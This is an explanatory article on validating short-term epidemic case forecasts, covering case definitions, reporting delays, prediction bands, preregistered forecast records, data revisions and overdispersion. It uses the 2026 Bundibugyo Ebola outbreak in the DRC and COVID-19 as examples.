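# Checking short-term epidemic case forecasts against later data

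## Case counts, forecasts and prediction bands

A short-term epidemic forecast estimates how many cases of a disease will have been reported by a date some days or weeks ahead. Health ministries, universities, international agencies and amateurs issue such forecasts during large outbreaks. The method can be as simple as extending a line on a chart. Hospital planners use the forecasts to estimate how many beds they will need next week. Forecasters cannot expect to predict the exact figure, so careful ones give a band with a lower and an upper limit. If the count published a few days later falls within the band, they report that the forecast held.

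Anyone can check a forecast against later case counts in a minute, but how useful the check is depends on things that a chart of cases does not show, including how long ago the people in the latest count were infected.

### What a case count measures

Health authorities publish case numbers in two forms. The cumulative count is the number of all cases reported so far, and new cases are those added in a day or a week. If the cumulative count was 950 on Monday and 1,000 on Tuesday, there were 50 new cases on Tuesday. On a chart, new cases fluctuate from day to day, while the cumulative count rises smoothly because each total includes all earlier cases, so one unusual day changes it little.

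The smoothness of cumulative counts has misled modellers. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) simulated 500 epidemics at each of three levels of reporting noise. They fitted a simple transmission model to each epidemic and calculated a 99% confidence interval for the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. When they fitted the model to cumulative counts, the interval contained the true number only about a quarter of the time. The fitting method treats each day's total as independent evidence, but any excess in one day's count carries over into every later total.

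Neither series records infections. An infected person first goes through an incubation period before symptoms start. The person then has to reach a clinic or surveillance team, someone has to register the case, and a laboratory has to test a sample and report the result. Rough estimates of the early delays exist for Bundibugyo virus, the species of Ebola virus behind the 2026 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). *Ebola Hemorrhagic Fever Associated with Novel Virus Strain, Uganda, 2007–2008* gives a median incubation period of one week, and the World Health Organization (WHO, 2026) gives a range of two to 21 days. Imperial College London's *How We Track an Epidemic in Real Time* (2026) puts the average time from first symptoms to a report at about five days. That is about twelve days from infection to report, and laboratory confirmation often comes later.

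The delay between infection and reporting varies between outbreaks. *Ebola virus disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 1976-2014* (Rosello, Mossoko and colleagues, 2015) reports an average of 12.9 days between first symptoms and notification in the 1995 outbreak at Kikwit. With an incubation period of a week, people reported as cases there on a given day would have been infected nearly three weeks earlier. For COVID-19 in California, the blog post *Coronavirus* (2020) allowed about a week each for the incubation period, the wait for a test and the wait for a result, or three weeks in all, with a realistic range of two to six. Because the delay differs from person to person, a sudden halt in infections would appear in the confirmed count as a gradual levelling off. By 27 March 2020 California had 4,643 confirmed cases and about 64,000 tests without a result. The post's author expected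 the people already tested to bring the total to between 10,000 and 40,000, which would at least double the count even if nobody else caught the virus.

With a twelve-day delay between infection and reporting, the cases reported on days 1 to 5 of a five-day forecast are mostly infections from seven to eleven days before day 0. The forecaster is therefore estimating how quickly existing infections will be reported. Neither a control measure that halves transmission on day 0 nor a new burst of spread will change the count much by day 5.

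Case counts change partly for reasons that have little to do with the disease. Few reports arrive on Saturdays and Sundays, according to *Nowcast-It* (2025), a paper on software that corrects for reporting delays. Counts also depend on which date is used, since the number of cases reported on a day can differ substantially from the number of people who fell ill that day, as *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* (2020) notes. When cases are counted by date of illness, the latest days are always incomplete because some reports have not yet arrived. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (2026) explains that the counts for those days will be too low unless the analyst estimates the missing cases, a step known as nowcasting. An outbreak can therefore seem to be slowing when it is not.

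Case counts also leave out some cases. Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reported in *Notes from the Field* that in August 2026 laboratories in the DRC were testing only 72% of the suspected cases that health workers had validated. More testing alone raises the count. WHO attributed part of that month's increase to wider surveillance, better laboratories and the clearing of backlogs, but the sustained rise to continued transmission. Authorities also revise figures they have already published. Forecasting reported cases therefore means predicting how cases will be tested and reported as well as how the disease will spread.

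### How outbreaks grow

The growth rate, r, is the proportional increase per day. If 1,000 cases grow by 50 in a day, r is about 0.05. While r stays constant growth is exponential, and the cumulative count t days from now is

C(t) = C(0) × e^(rt).

If cases grow exponentially at a rate of r a day, they double every ln 2 / r days, or about 0.693 / r. A growth rate of 0.05 a day gives a doubling time of 13.9 days. McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus*, use doubling times of 14, 10 and 7 days, with growth rates of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.1 a day respectively. A small difference in r has little effect on projected cases over a few days but a large effect over a few months.

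Epidemics need not grow exponentially. Chowell, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2024), in *GrowthPredict*, use a more general formula in which new cases per day equal a × C^p, where C is the cumulative count, a is a constant, and p lies between 0 and 1. Growth is exponential when p = 1, and the number of new cases is the same every day when p = 0. For values in between, daily cases rise, but more slowly than they would under exponential growth. They expect this slower growth for Ebola, which spreads through close contact and so cannot reach a whole population at once.

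Every outbreak eventually stops accelerating. People become more careful, health workers isolate the sick, and in some diseases fewer people without immunity are left to infect. In the textbook case, the curve of cumulative cases starts shallow, steepens, then flattens towards a final total. The point where it stops steepening is the inflection point, which is the peak on a chart of new cases. The peak is hard to identify as it happens, because reports peak later than infections and a low count may be the start of the decline or only the result of reduced weekend reporting.

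Many outbreaks do not follow this single rise and fall. The software toolbox *SpatialWavePredict* (2024) models an epidemic as the sum of several growth processes that start at different times, which can produce waves of varying shape and size. A disease that has nearly died out in one town may be starting to spread quickly in the next. In that case the national curve flattens past what looks like its inflection point, then steepens again.

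### Forecasts and scenario projections

The forecast origin is the date of the last data that a forecast uses, and the horizon is the time from the origin to the date forecast. In *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) calls it essential to specify both the time of a forecast and its horizon. A forecast may be published well after its origin. If a "five-day forecast" appears on Friday but uses data only through Tuesday, three of its days may already be over. Errors tend to grow with the horizon, so an error of 60 cases that is poor for a one-day forecast might be excellent for a one-month forecast.

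A forecast describes what is expected to happen, whereas a scenario projection describes what would happen if named assumptions held. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, point out that both rest on assumptions, for instance about how people will behave. When making a forecast, the modeller includes uncertainty about these assumptions, which widens the range of predicted outcomes. For a scenario projection, the modeller fixes the assumptions of interest and usually gives no probability that they will come true.

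To judge a scenario projection by the outcome, one has to know which scenario took place. In *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention simulated the DRC outbreak up to 22 August 2026 under different levels of isolation, starting from an assumed 50 deaths by 24 May. With 20% of patients isolated, 65% of the simulated outbreaks reached 20,000 cases, compared with 17% when half were isolated and 1% when 70% were. The DRC had reported 5,458 confirmed cases by 21 August, but this count is not enough to tell whether the projections were right. The simulations covered all cases, confirmed or not, and the published indicators had no current figure for the share of confirmed patients whom health workers isolated promptly.

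Runge and colleagues add that a modeller can turn scenarios into a forecast by giving each one a probability. Someone who thought 20%, 50% and 70% isolation equally likely, and nothing else possible, would average the three results and forecast a 28% chance of 20,000 cases. That forecast can be checked in a way the three separate results cannot, although a single outbreak would be weak evidence for or against it.

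The terms "projection" and "forecast" are not used uniformly. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* (2024) summarises a talk in which the epidemiologist Marc Baguelin kept "projection" for an extrapolation that assumes present conditions stay constant. Many of the trend lines that people draw in the first weeks of an outbreak are projections in this sense. But once people put a band around such a line and report that later counts fell inside it, they are using it as a forecast, and it is fair to judge it as one. They cannot then excuse a count outside the band by saying that conditions changed.

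A scenario projection has served its purpose if it prompts people to prevent the scenario, even though later data then differ from it. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* (2020) notes that the United States and the United Kingdom took significant national action against COVID-19 only after Imperial College London projected millions of deaths without social distancing. After they acted, the epidemic departed from the worst case.

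### Prediction bands and confidence intervals

A prediction band, which statisticians call a prediction interval, is a lower and an upper limit for a future count, stated in advance, together with the probability that the count will fall between them, called the band's nominal level. Bands are often central, meaning that the count is as likely to fall below the band as above it, so an 80% band leaves a 10% chance on each side. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected US forecasts from many teams, asked each team for central bands at levels from 10% to 98%, as Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) describe in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. A band for day 5 applies only to that day, and the chance that at least one of several days falls outside its band is larger than the chance for any one of them.

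A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the average number of new cases per day that a model would give if its parameters were known exactly. It is narrower than a prediction band because it leaves out the random variation of daily counts around that average. If a forecaster knew for certain that an outbreak was producing 50 new cases a day on average, the confidence interval for the average would shrink to a point, but a prediction band for tomorrow would still have to allow for a count of 41 or 63.

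In the simplest case, a straight line fitted to scattered points, the variance for predicting a single new observation is the variance of the estimated average plus the variance of individual observations around that average. The confidence interval uses only the variance of the estimated average. In a worked example from the University of Texas at Austin's *Using confidence intervals when prediction intervals are needed*, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 6.6 to 7.6, and the 95% prediction interval for a single new value runs from 5.1 to 9.1, about four times as wide. More data would narrow the confidence interval almost without limit but would not reduce the scatter of individual observations.

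Forecasts over time have further sources of error. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016) lists five: the randomness of individual observations, the estimates of the model's parameters, the choice of its structure (such as how many past days it uses), uncertainty about whether the model was right for the past, and uncertainty about whether it will remain right. A prediction band should cover all five, not only the parameter error that a confidence interval covers, but in practice the standard methods fall short. Chatfield also found that prediction intervals are too narrow on average, because modellers calculate them as though the fitted model were true and conditions would not change.

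McCabe and colleagues used reported deaths to estimate the size of the DRC Ebola outbreak on 27 May 2026. With one set of assumptions about the doubling time, the fatality rate and the share of suspected deaths that were due to Ebola, they estimated 451 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 396 to 511. When they varied the assumptions, the results ranged from 306 to 2,521. These are estimates of a current total, not forecasts, but an interval around a projected curve also leaves out this uncertainty if the assumptions were fixed beforehand. Some authors also write "confidence interval" when they mean a prediction interval, so readers can't tell from a chart's label which errors the interval includes.

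### The example outbreak

A hypothetical outbreak has 1,000 cumulative cases on day 0 and is adding 50 new cases a day. Its growth rate is 50 / 1,000, or 0.05 a day, and if growth is exponential, the count will double in about 14 days.

An outbreak with 1,000 cumulative cases and 50 new cases a day could grow in several ways. If it keeps adding 50 cases a day, the cumulative count on day 5 will be 1,250. If it grows exponentially, the count will be 1,284. Chowell and colleagues' formula for growth between these two, with the growth exponent p set to 0.5, gives 1,266. These counts differ by at most 34 cases, less than one day's reports. By day 28 they reach 2,400, 4,055 and 2,890, respectively.

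Suppose a forecaster publishes a prediction band on day 0 for each of the next five days, and all five counts fall inside their bands. What can we learn from this about the outbreak or the forecaster?

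## Writing the forecast down before the data arrive

Five counts inside five forecast bands are evidence of a good forecast only if the counts could have fallen outside the bands. A forecaster who has not said beforehand which count the bands refer to, or on which dates, can choose after seeing the data, and some choice will nearly always turn a miss into a hit. This can happen without cheating, because someone who looks at three websites and finds one that agrees with the forecast may sincerely think it the best of the three. The forecaster can prevent this by publishing a short, dated record of these choices before the first count comes out.

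### What to count, and where

The written forecast first defines the quantity being predicted, because "cases" can mean new or cumulative cases, and confirmed or suspected ones. In late May 2026, the suspected and confirmed Ebola counts in the DRC moved in opposite directions. According to *Weekly External Situation Report 03* (2026), from the WHO's regional office for Africa, health authorities had reported 1,077 suspected cases, but only 116 were still under investigation on 31 May. They had moved people who tested positive to the confirmed count and removed those who tested negative. Iraola Iribarren (2026), in *WHO drastically revises Ebola case count in Congo down to 116*, wrote that the outbreak might be smaller than people had thought. Yet over the same week the confirmed count had tripled, from 105 to 321. A forecast of a fall in "cases" and a forecast of a rise could therefore both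 have been called correct.

Suspected cases are also hard to follow over time. Global.health, a project that compiles individual case records from public sources, stopped updating its count of suspected cases at 906, the figure in the Congolese report for 27 May, because later reports no longer gave local detail. The 20 November edition of its *Ebola BVD* (2026) cautions that this number is a partial snapshot. Anyone who checked a June forecast against it would be using a count that was no longer being updated.

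The choice between forecasting new and cumulative cases matters because the same error is a much smaller percentage of the cumulative count. Suppose the forecaster in the example outbreak expects 57 new cases on day 3 and the ministry reports 90. The forecast of new cases is too low by 33, more than half the expected number. If the first two days went as forecast, the cumulative forecast is also too low by 33, but that is only about 3% of the expected 1,162. A forecaster who has not chosen between the two before the data arrive can report only the smaller percentage.

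Death counts can also differ by source. Metaculus' *How many deaths will be attributed to the 2026 Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak* (2026), a question on a public forecasting site, asked for the number of deaths in Ituri province that Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, would report by 31 May. The forecasters' combined estimate was 187, and the answer was 301. WHO AFRO counted 48 confirmed deaths in the whole country on that date. Most of the difference is probably suspected deaths, which had reached 246. The estimate was therefore much too low by one count and nearly four times the other. The question had named Africa CDC as its source, so the count of 301 applied.

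The record should also name the place the forecast covers. On 12 August, WHO counted 4,665 confirmed cases in the DRC and 4,686 in the DRC, Uganda and France together. The choice of province can matter more. Of the 118 new cases that the DRC reported for 11 August, 98 were in Ituri and 18 in North Kivu. A forecaster who is wrong about the country may still be right about one province, and could report only that province if the record doesn't name the place. Totals for several countries can also mix dates. Pačes and Liegertová (2026), in *Sources and further reading*, note that a WHO table of 24 August added a Congolese count for 22 August to a Ugandan count for 21 July and a French one for 6 July.

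### Which source decides

The DRC's national public health institute, INSP, issues a numbered situation report for each day. Its *Rapport de Situation de la 17ème Épidémie de la Maladie à Virus* (2026) for 11 August gives 4,566 confirmed cases. Other organisations repeat the Congolese totals after varying delays. The 17 August edition of Global.health's *Ebola BVD* (2026) has data only up to 8 August. TravelHealthPro's *Outbreak Updates* (2026), from a British service for travellers, lists WHO's total for 12 August under 14 August. News outlets also use official figures, including Associated Press' *Congo’s Ebola outbreak reaches 5,000 cases as it outpaces response efforts* (2026), Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola cases top 5,300 as UN warns outbreak "growing exponentially"* (2026) and Contagion's *Ebola Update* (2026), which takes its numbers from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control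 (ECDC). PandemiX Center, a Danish university group, publishes a weekly digest based on a Congolese dashboard. The two relevant issues are *Pandemiology Watch (August 12-18, 2026)* (2026) and *Pandemiology Watch (August 19-25, 2026)* (2026).

| Publisher | Date given | Confirmed cases in the DRC | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global.health | 8 August | 4,294 | Appeared on 17 August |
| INSP | 11 August | 4,566 | Original report |
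| WHO | 12 August | 4,665 | |
| TravelHealthPro | 14 August | 4,665 | Total for 12 August |
| Associated Press | 16 August | 5,021 | |
| PandemiX Center | 18 August | 4,566 | Total for 11 August |
| Contagion | 18 August | 5,208 | |
| PandemiX Center | 20 August | 3,575 | Probably a misprint |
| Xinhua | 20 August | 5,375 | |

Two case totals are dated 18 August, 4,566 and 5,208. The lower one, from the digest, is a week old, since it appears with 2,128 deaths, INSP's figure for 11 August. The totals for 20 August, 3,575 and 5,375, differ by 1,800, the only gap above a thousand between totals for the same day. This is almost certainly a typing error, because two digits are swapped, both publishers give 2,557 deaths, and a cumulative count of 3,575 would be 991 below the digest's figure from a week before. INSP's 4,566 and WHO's 4,665 also look like swapped digits, but they are genuine totals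 for consecutive days. The trackers did not really disagree about the size of the outbreak. Even so, a forecast of 4,400 to 4,700 cases for 18 August and a forecast of 5,100 to 5,300 would both have been counted as correct, each against a page with that date.

Even careful trackers treat the same data differently, so naming one in the forecast is not enough. In INSP's report 59, the health zones of Ituri added up to 1,706 confirmed cases, while the provincial total was 1,772. Global.health left out the whole report, but *Case and death trajectory chart* (Pačes and Liegertová, 2026) kept it in its series. After the DRC corrected its data for Ituri at the end of October, Global.health built its totals from INSP's table of the last 24 hours and warned that they might not match INSP's cumulative figures.

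The record should also name the original publisher and the table. INSP's reports for 6 to 9 August left out the table of individual health zones, so nobody could have checked a forecast for the city of Bunia on those four days, although the provincial totals continued. When the table returned on 10 August, the counts jumped. The choice of table affects national figures too. Pačes and Liegertová found that INSP reported 118 new cases for 11 August although the cumulative count rose by 117, because staff were still cleaning the database.

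### The dates, the band and the baseline

The record should give the forecast origin as well as the date of posting. A five-day forecast made from Global.health's edition of 17 August would end on 13 August, and INSP's report for 11 August had been public since the 12th. A forecaster who had seen that report, or only a headline about it, would already know most of the outcome. Others can confirm that the forecast came before the data if it has a time of posting on a public site that keeps old versions, but not if it is only a file on the forecaster's own computer.

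A forecast should be checked on dates that the case counts refer to, since publication dates shift. CEMAC's *Rapport situation Ebola Sit Rep MVE 28.07.2026* (2026), a bulletin of the Central African Economic and Monetary Community, gives 26 July as the date the DRC passed 3,000 confirmed cases, but its total for 25 July is already 3,200. One of the two dates is probably a publication date. Listing the dates in advance also stops the forecaster from checking every day and reporting only the days when the forecast was most accurate.

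The written forecast also needs the limits of the band and its nominal level. Without limits, someone who wrote "about 1,285 by day 5" can decide on seeing 1,360 that "about" meant give or take a hundred. Counts should fall outside an 80% band about one time in five and outside a 95% band about one time in twenty. Without the nominal level, readers can't tell whether a band that missed twice in ten forecasts was poor or performed as its author expected. How wide to make the band is a separate question, but the forecaster has to settle it before the count arrives.

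The record also needs a baseline forecast, such as one that assumes daily new cases will stay at today's level. Without one, the forecaster can take credit for accuracy that anyone could have matched by repeating the latest count, or can choose a weak baseline after seeing the data. The baseline should also have an uncertainty band, so that the same scoring method works for both forecasts.

### Missing and revised counts

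Some reports never appear. According to Global.health, INSP did not release its reports for 28 and 29 July, 3 October and 2 November. Global.health estimated the 2 November figure by subtracting the 1 November total from the 3 November total. Pačes and Liegertová leave such days blank. Either rule will do if the forecaster adopts it beforehand. Otherwise the forecaster could leave out days that might count against the forecast and estimate only those that support it.

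Revisions are harder to deal with. In late July the confirmed count jumped when INSP merged the provincial databases. INSP attributed most of the rise to the merger, and CEMAC also listed it among the causes. A forecaster whose band missed that day could fairly object that the virus had not caused the miss. A rule could void any day on which the authority announces a merger, but it is fair only if it voids hits too, and only if the authority's statement triggers it, not the forecaster's suspicion. It is simpler to count the day and add a note. ECDC's *Ebola disease outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) describes the DRC's figures as "under continuous review and harmonisation", so a forecaster who voids every affected day may have few left.

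The last entry is the end of the validation window. A forecaster who can stop at any time will be tempted to stop while the counts are still inside the bands. After an early miss, a forecaster can also continue until the counts drift back in and then report that the forecast "recovered".

### Data vintages

A data vintage is a series as it stood on a given date, before later corrections. In the example outbreak, the ministry reports 1,000 cumulative cases on day 0, and a forecaster who expects 50 more a day forecasts 1,250 for day 5. The ministry reports 1,250 that day. On day 10 it finds 60 cases from before day 0 in a provincial database and corrects the whole series, raising the count to 1,060 for day 0 and 1,310 for day 5. The forecast matches the day 5 vintage exactly but is 60 below the day 10 vintage.

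If someone tests the same method a month later on the corrected table, it starts from 1,060, gives 1,310 and looks perfect again. But forecasters on day 0 did not have the corrected figure, so the test makes the method look more accurate than it was. The effect is larger for counts by date of illness, because the false decline in the latest days has disappeared from the table by the time anyone runs the test. A fair test on past data therefore has to use the data as they stood at each forecast origin, which is possible only if someone saved them.

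Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting*, compared a new method with forecasts that other teams had made during the first months of COVID-19. They chose the method's settings entirely on simulated outbreaks, so they could not tune those settings to the way 2020 turned out. Later knowledge can also enter such a test through corrected case counts, which can help a method however its designers chose its settings.

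The forecaster also has to decide which version of the data to score against. The first-reported count is available within days. It is what the public saw and what a forecast of reported cases was meant to predict, but it contains mistakes, some as obvious as those in the totals in INSP's report 59. Later figures correct many of these mistakes and usually come closer to the number of people who fell ill, but revisions can continue indefinitely. The DRC was still adjusting Ituri's figures on 29 October, more than five months after it declared the outbreak. A forecaster who promises to use the "final" data without setting a date can therefore wait for a version that suits the forecast. Some revisions also reflect new definitions that no forecaster could have foreseen.

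For cumulative counts by date of report, as in the DRC, it seems better to score the forecast against the first-reported figure, provided that the forecaster repeats the check on a later version of the data and gives both results. For counts by date of illness or hospital admission, the first figure is too incomplete to use, so the forecaster should record in advance a fixed delay after which the count will be taken. Wolffram's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Collaborative Disease Forecasting in Real-Time*, evaluates estimates of COVID-19 hospitalisations in Germany. It checks how the scores depend on which version counts as "final", and it includes an alternative target with a maximum reporting delay of 40 days.

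Whichever version of the data is used to score the forecast, the forecaster should save a copy of each report on the day it appears, because websites overwrite their tables. Each row of the file that Pačes and Liegertová publish gives the date of the data, the report number and a link to the report, so others can trace any figure.

### Forecast hubs and preregistration

Forecast hubs make most of these decisions for the forecaster. A hub collects forecasts of the same quantities from many teams, on the same schedule and in the same format. In the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, teams uploaded files to a public repository that logged the time of every change, so nobody could alter an old forecast unnoticed. The hub specified Johns Hopkins University's counts as the data for scoring case forecasts and defined a week as Sunday to Saturday.

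The hub asked for a standard set of quantiles instead of one band. The forecaster thinks the count has a 10% chance of falling below the 10% quantile, and the 10% and 90% quantiles together make an 80% band. The eleven central bands that Bracher and colleagues describe need 22 quantiles, and the median makes 23. A team that has supplied all of them cannot claim later that it meant the wider band. The full set also shows whether a team was overconfident only in its narrow bands or at every level.

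Hubs can check much of this automatically. The German hubs that Wolffram helped build and run used software to validate each submission, combine the teams' forecasts and produce the evaluation. A single record doesn't stop a team from making many forecasts and mentioning only the good ones. With a fixed schedule, everyone can see the gaps if a team skips the weeks in which it feels unsure. Wolffram reports how complete the submissions were alongside the scores.

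A hub does not by itself settle how its organisers will judge the forecasts. They could still look at the results and then choose the weeks, horizons or score that favour one model. They may be tempted to do so because they often enter models themselves, as Wolffram's institute in Karlsruhe did in the German hospitalisation project. Researchers can guard against this by preregistering the evaluation. They deposit a dated public plan before the data exist, and readers can later compare the plan with what the researchers did. Wolffram's work includes a preregistered study of short-term COVID-19 forecasts for Germany and Poland during the second wave.

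Researchers may depart from the plan if a data source closes, a team misses a deadline, or a rule no longer makes sense, but they have to say so. The thesis, for example, lists the hospitalisation project's deviations from its protocol in an appendix. A forecaster working alone can get much the same protection by posting a complete record and not changing it afterwards.

### A record for the example outbreak

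The forecaster in the example outbreak expects exponential growth of 0.05 a day and posts this record on day 0.

| Entry | What the forecaster writes |
|---|---|
| Posted | Day 0, 20:00, two hours after the ministry's report for day 0 |
| Quantity | Cumulative laboratory-confirmed cases, without suspected or probable ones |
| Place | The whole country, without cases abroad |
| Source | The ministry's daily situation report, first table, national total |
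| Forecast origin | Day 0: 1,000 cumulative cases, 50 new |
| Dates to check | Days 1 to 5, by date of the data |
| Forecast and 80% band | Day 1: 1,051 (1,030 to 1,075)<br>Day 2: 1,105 (1,075 to 1,140)<br>Day 3: 1,162 (1,120 to 1,205)<br>Day 4: 1,221 (1,170 to 1,275)<br>Day 5: 1,284 (1,225 to 1,345) |
| Method for the band | Forecast plus or minus 1.28 standard deviations, rounded to the nearest 5. Variance = 5 × expected new cases since day 0 + (10% of expected new cases)² |
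| Baseline forecast | 50 new cases every day, so 1,050, 1,100, 1,150, 1,200 and 1,250, with bands of the same width |
| Revised data | The first published figure for each date decides. A second check uses the table as it stands on day 28, and the forecaster publishes both |
| Merged databases or cleared backlogs | The day counts, with a note |
| Missing data | No estimates. If no report for a date has appeared by day 8, that date has no result and the forecaster lists it as missing |
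| End of validation window | Day 5. The forecaster posts the result on day 9, whatever it is |

Anyone can recalculate the limits from the entry on method. For day 5 the forecaster expects 284 new cases, and 28.4 is 10% of 284, so the variance is 5 × 284 + 28.4², or about 2,227. The standard deviation is then about 47, and 1.28 times 47 gives limits about 60 cases either side of 1,284. The factor of 5 and the 10% are the forecaster's assumptions, which critics can dispute on day 0, before the data arrive.

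The result can depend on which day the forecast window ends. Suppose the outbreak keeps adding exactly 50 cases a day, so the forecaster is wrong about exponential growth. On day 5 the count is 1,250, well inside the forecast band. If the forecaster had extended the same method to day 9, the band would have started at about 1,470, and the count of 1,450 would have fallen below it. Someone free to choose the last day after seeing the data would choose day 5 and avoid the miss. Here the forecaster recorded day 5 as the last day in advance, so the five hits are a fair result for those five days. A forecast for day 9 would have to be recorded and checked separately.

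## How wide the band should be

The forecaster in the example outbreak set the band's width by assuming a variance of five times the expected number of new cases, and added 10% of that number for uncertainty about the trend. Whether these assumptions are reasonable depends on how much daily counts vary and how precisely anyone can estimate a growth rate from a few weeks of data.

The arithmetic is simplest for the baseline forecast of 50 new cases a day, or 350 over the next seven days. The reports already include the first 1,000 cases, so adding 1,000 to both ends of the band for these 350 cases gives the band for the cumulative count on day 7.

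### Random variation in daily counts

The simplest model of a count is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a fixed average rate. Its variance equals its mean, so the seven-day total has a variance of 350 and a standard deviation of √350, or about 19. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so the 95% band runs from 313 to 387.

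This band is too narrow because cases do not occur independently. Suppose 50 people each infect one other person on average, with Poisson variation. The next generation of cases has a mean of 50 and a variance of 50. The generation after that also has a mean of 50, but a variance of 100, because any surplus in one generation infects more people in the next. *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty* (2022) proves in general that, once an infection can have spread beyond the people the first case infected, the number of people infected varies more than a Poisson count would. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion. *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* (Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) lists superspreading events and incomplete reporting among its causes.

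The usual remedy is the negative binomial distribution, whose variance is

variance = mean + mean² / k.

A small k means a lot of extra variation, and as k grows the distribution approaches the Poisson. With k = 10 and a mean of 50 cases a day, the daily variance is 50 + 250 = 300, six times the Poisson value. If the days vary independently, the seven-day total has a variance of 2,100 and a standard deviation of about 46, so the band runs from 260 to 440.

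A forecaster can estimate k from past counts by rearranging the formula: k = mean² / (variance − mean). Daily counts that scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of about 17 give k = 2,500 / 250 = 10. The forecaster should account for weekday effects first because, as Němcová and colleagues point out, a model without them treats the regular weekend dip as noise, which can make the intervals too wide.

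The width of the band depends as much on whether the days vary independently as on k. If one large cluster or a slow laboratory raises or lowers all seven daily counts together, applying k = 10 to the weekly total is more realistic. The variance is then 350 + 350² / 10 = 12,600, and the band runs from 130 to 570.

Němcová and colleagues simulated 1,000 outbreaks in each of several settings to test how a wrong Poisson assumption affects estimates of the effective reproduction number, the average number of people whom one case infects at that point in the outbreak. When the variance was 1.5 times the mean, 90% intervals based on the Poisson distribution contained the true value 82% of the time. When it was six times the mean, as in the example outbreak, they contained it only 50% of the time. Intervals from three methods that allowed for overdispersion contained it close to 90% of the time.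 The same arithmetic applies to a future count whose average is known. In the example outbreak, a 95% Poisson band would contain the later count about 58% of the time even if the forecaster had the average exactly right.

Real counts vary less than this in some diseases. For influenza hospital admissions, *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) reports that 15–20% of days fell outside a 95% Poisson band around the fitted trend. With a variance of 2.5 times the mean, about 5% fell outside, as expected for a 95% band. In other outbreaks, counts spike suddenly, for instance when a ministry clears a backlog. For those, *Mid-Epidemic Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* (2020) suggests distributions with heavier tails than the negative binomial, which give very high daily counts a higher probability.

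Cedar News' *Accounting for Overdispersion Improves Prediction Interval Coverage in Early Outbreak Models* (2026) describes how researchers compared three ways to fit a curve to early outbreak data: Gaussian least squares, Poisson regression and negative binomial regression. They tried each with an exponential curve, for rapid early growth, and with an S-shaped Gompertz curve, for when the total flattens. As the headline indicates, prediction interval coverage improved when they allowed for overdispersion.

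Unlike the Poisson method, the Gaussian method can estimate any amount of scatter, but in its basic form it assumes the same amount throughout. In an outbreak that has grown from 10 to 50 cases a day, with k = 10, the daily standard deviation has risen from about 4 to 17. A single value fitted to the whole period will be too small for the days being forecast.

### Doubt about the growth rate

So far the calculation has assumed an average of 50 new cases a day, which means a growth rate of zero. If the true rate is r, the expected number of new cases on day t is 50 × e^(rt), or roughly 50 × (1 + rt) when rt is small. The error in the expected seven-day total is therefore about 50 × r × (1 + 2 + … + 7) = 1,400r. If the forecaster's uncertainty about r has a standard deviation of 0.02 a day, the resulting error has a standard deviation of 28 cases. Variances of independent errors add, so the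 total variance is 2,100 + 784 = 2,884. The standard deviation is 54, and the band runs from 245 to 455.

The figure of 0.02 is about the precision that two weeks of data can provide. *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (2020) describes a standard way of estimating r, a negative binomial regression in which the logarithm of the expected daily count follows a straight line with slope r. With fifteen daily counts of about 50 and k = 10, the standard error of r is 0.021, compared with 0.008 under Poisson noise. A forecaster who wrongly assumes Poisson noise therefore makes the band too narrow, both by understating the scatter of future counts and by overstating how precisely past counts determine the trend.

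Over 28 days the same assumptions give a very different result.

| | 7 days | 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Expected new cases | 350 | 1,400 |
| Standard deviation from daily noise | 46 | 92 |
| Standard deviation from the growth rate | 28 | 406 |
| Both together | 54 | 416 |
| 95% band | 245 to 455 | 584 to 2,216 |
| Share of the variance due to noise | 73% | 5% |

High and low days partly cancel out, so making the forecast period four times as long only doubles the standard deviation due to noise. An error in the growth rate makes each day's forecast worse than the last, and these errors add up, so the resulting standard deviation grows roughly with the square of the horizon. In the example outbreak, the two standard deviations are equal at about ten days. A hospital planning for next week mainly needs a realistic k. For planning next month, k hardly matters, and the forecaster should focus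 on the growth rate.

The rule the forecaster published on day 0 works well on the shorter horizon. For 350 expected cases it gives a variance of 5 × 350 + 35² = 2,975 and a standard deviation of 55, almost the same as the full calculation. For 1,400 cases it gives a standard deviation of 163, while the full calculation gives 416. A fixed 10% for uncertainty in the trend is reasonable for a week but much too small for a month.

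### What the calculation still leaves out

The calculation treats today's average of 50 cases as known, but the forecaster has to estimate it from noisy counts. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* (2024) gives a formula with one term for the error in the estimated mean and another for the noise in the new count. If the 50 is an average of the past seven days and the forecast covers the next seven, each term contributes a variance of 2,100. With the growth rate included, the standard deviation is 71 and the band runs from 212 to 488. Averaging over more days would reduce the error in the estimated mean, but older counts are a less reliable guide to the present level if the outbreak is growing.

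Transmission can also change after the forecast origin. Temfack and Wyse (2025), in *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation*, let the logarithm of the transmission rate drift at random, so uncertainty about the rate grows with the forecast horizon. If the growth rate in the example outbreak changes each day by a random step with a standard deviation of 0.005, this adds a standard deviation of about 10 cases over seven days and about 250 over 28 days.

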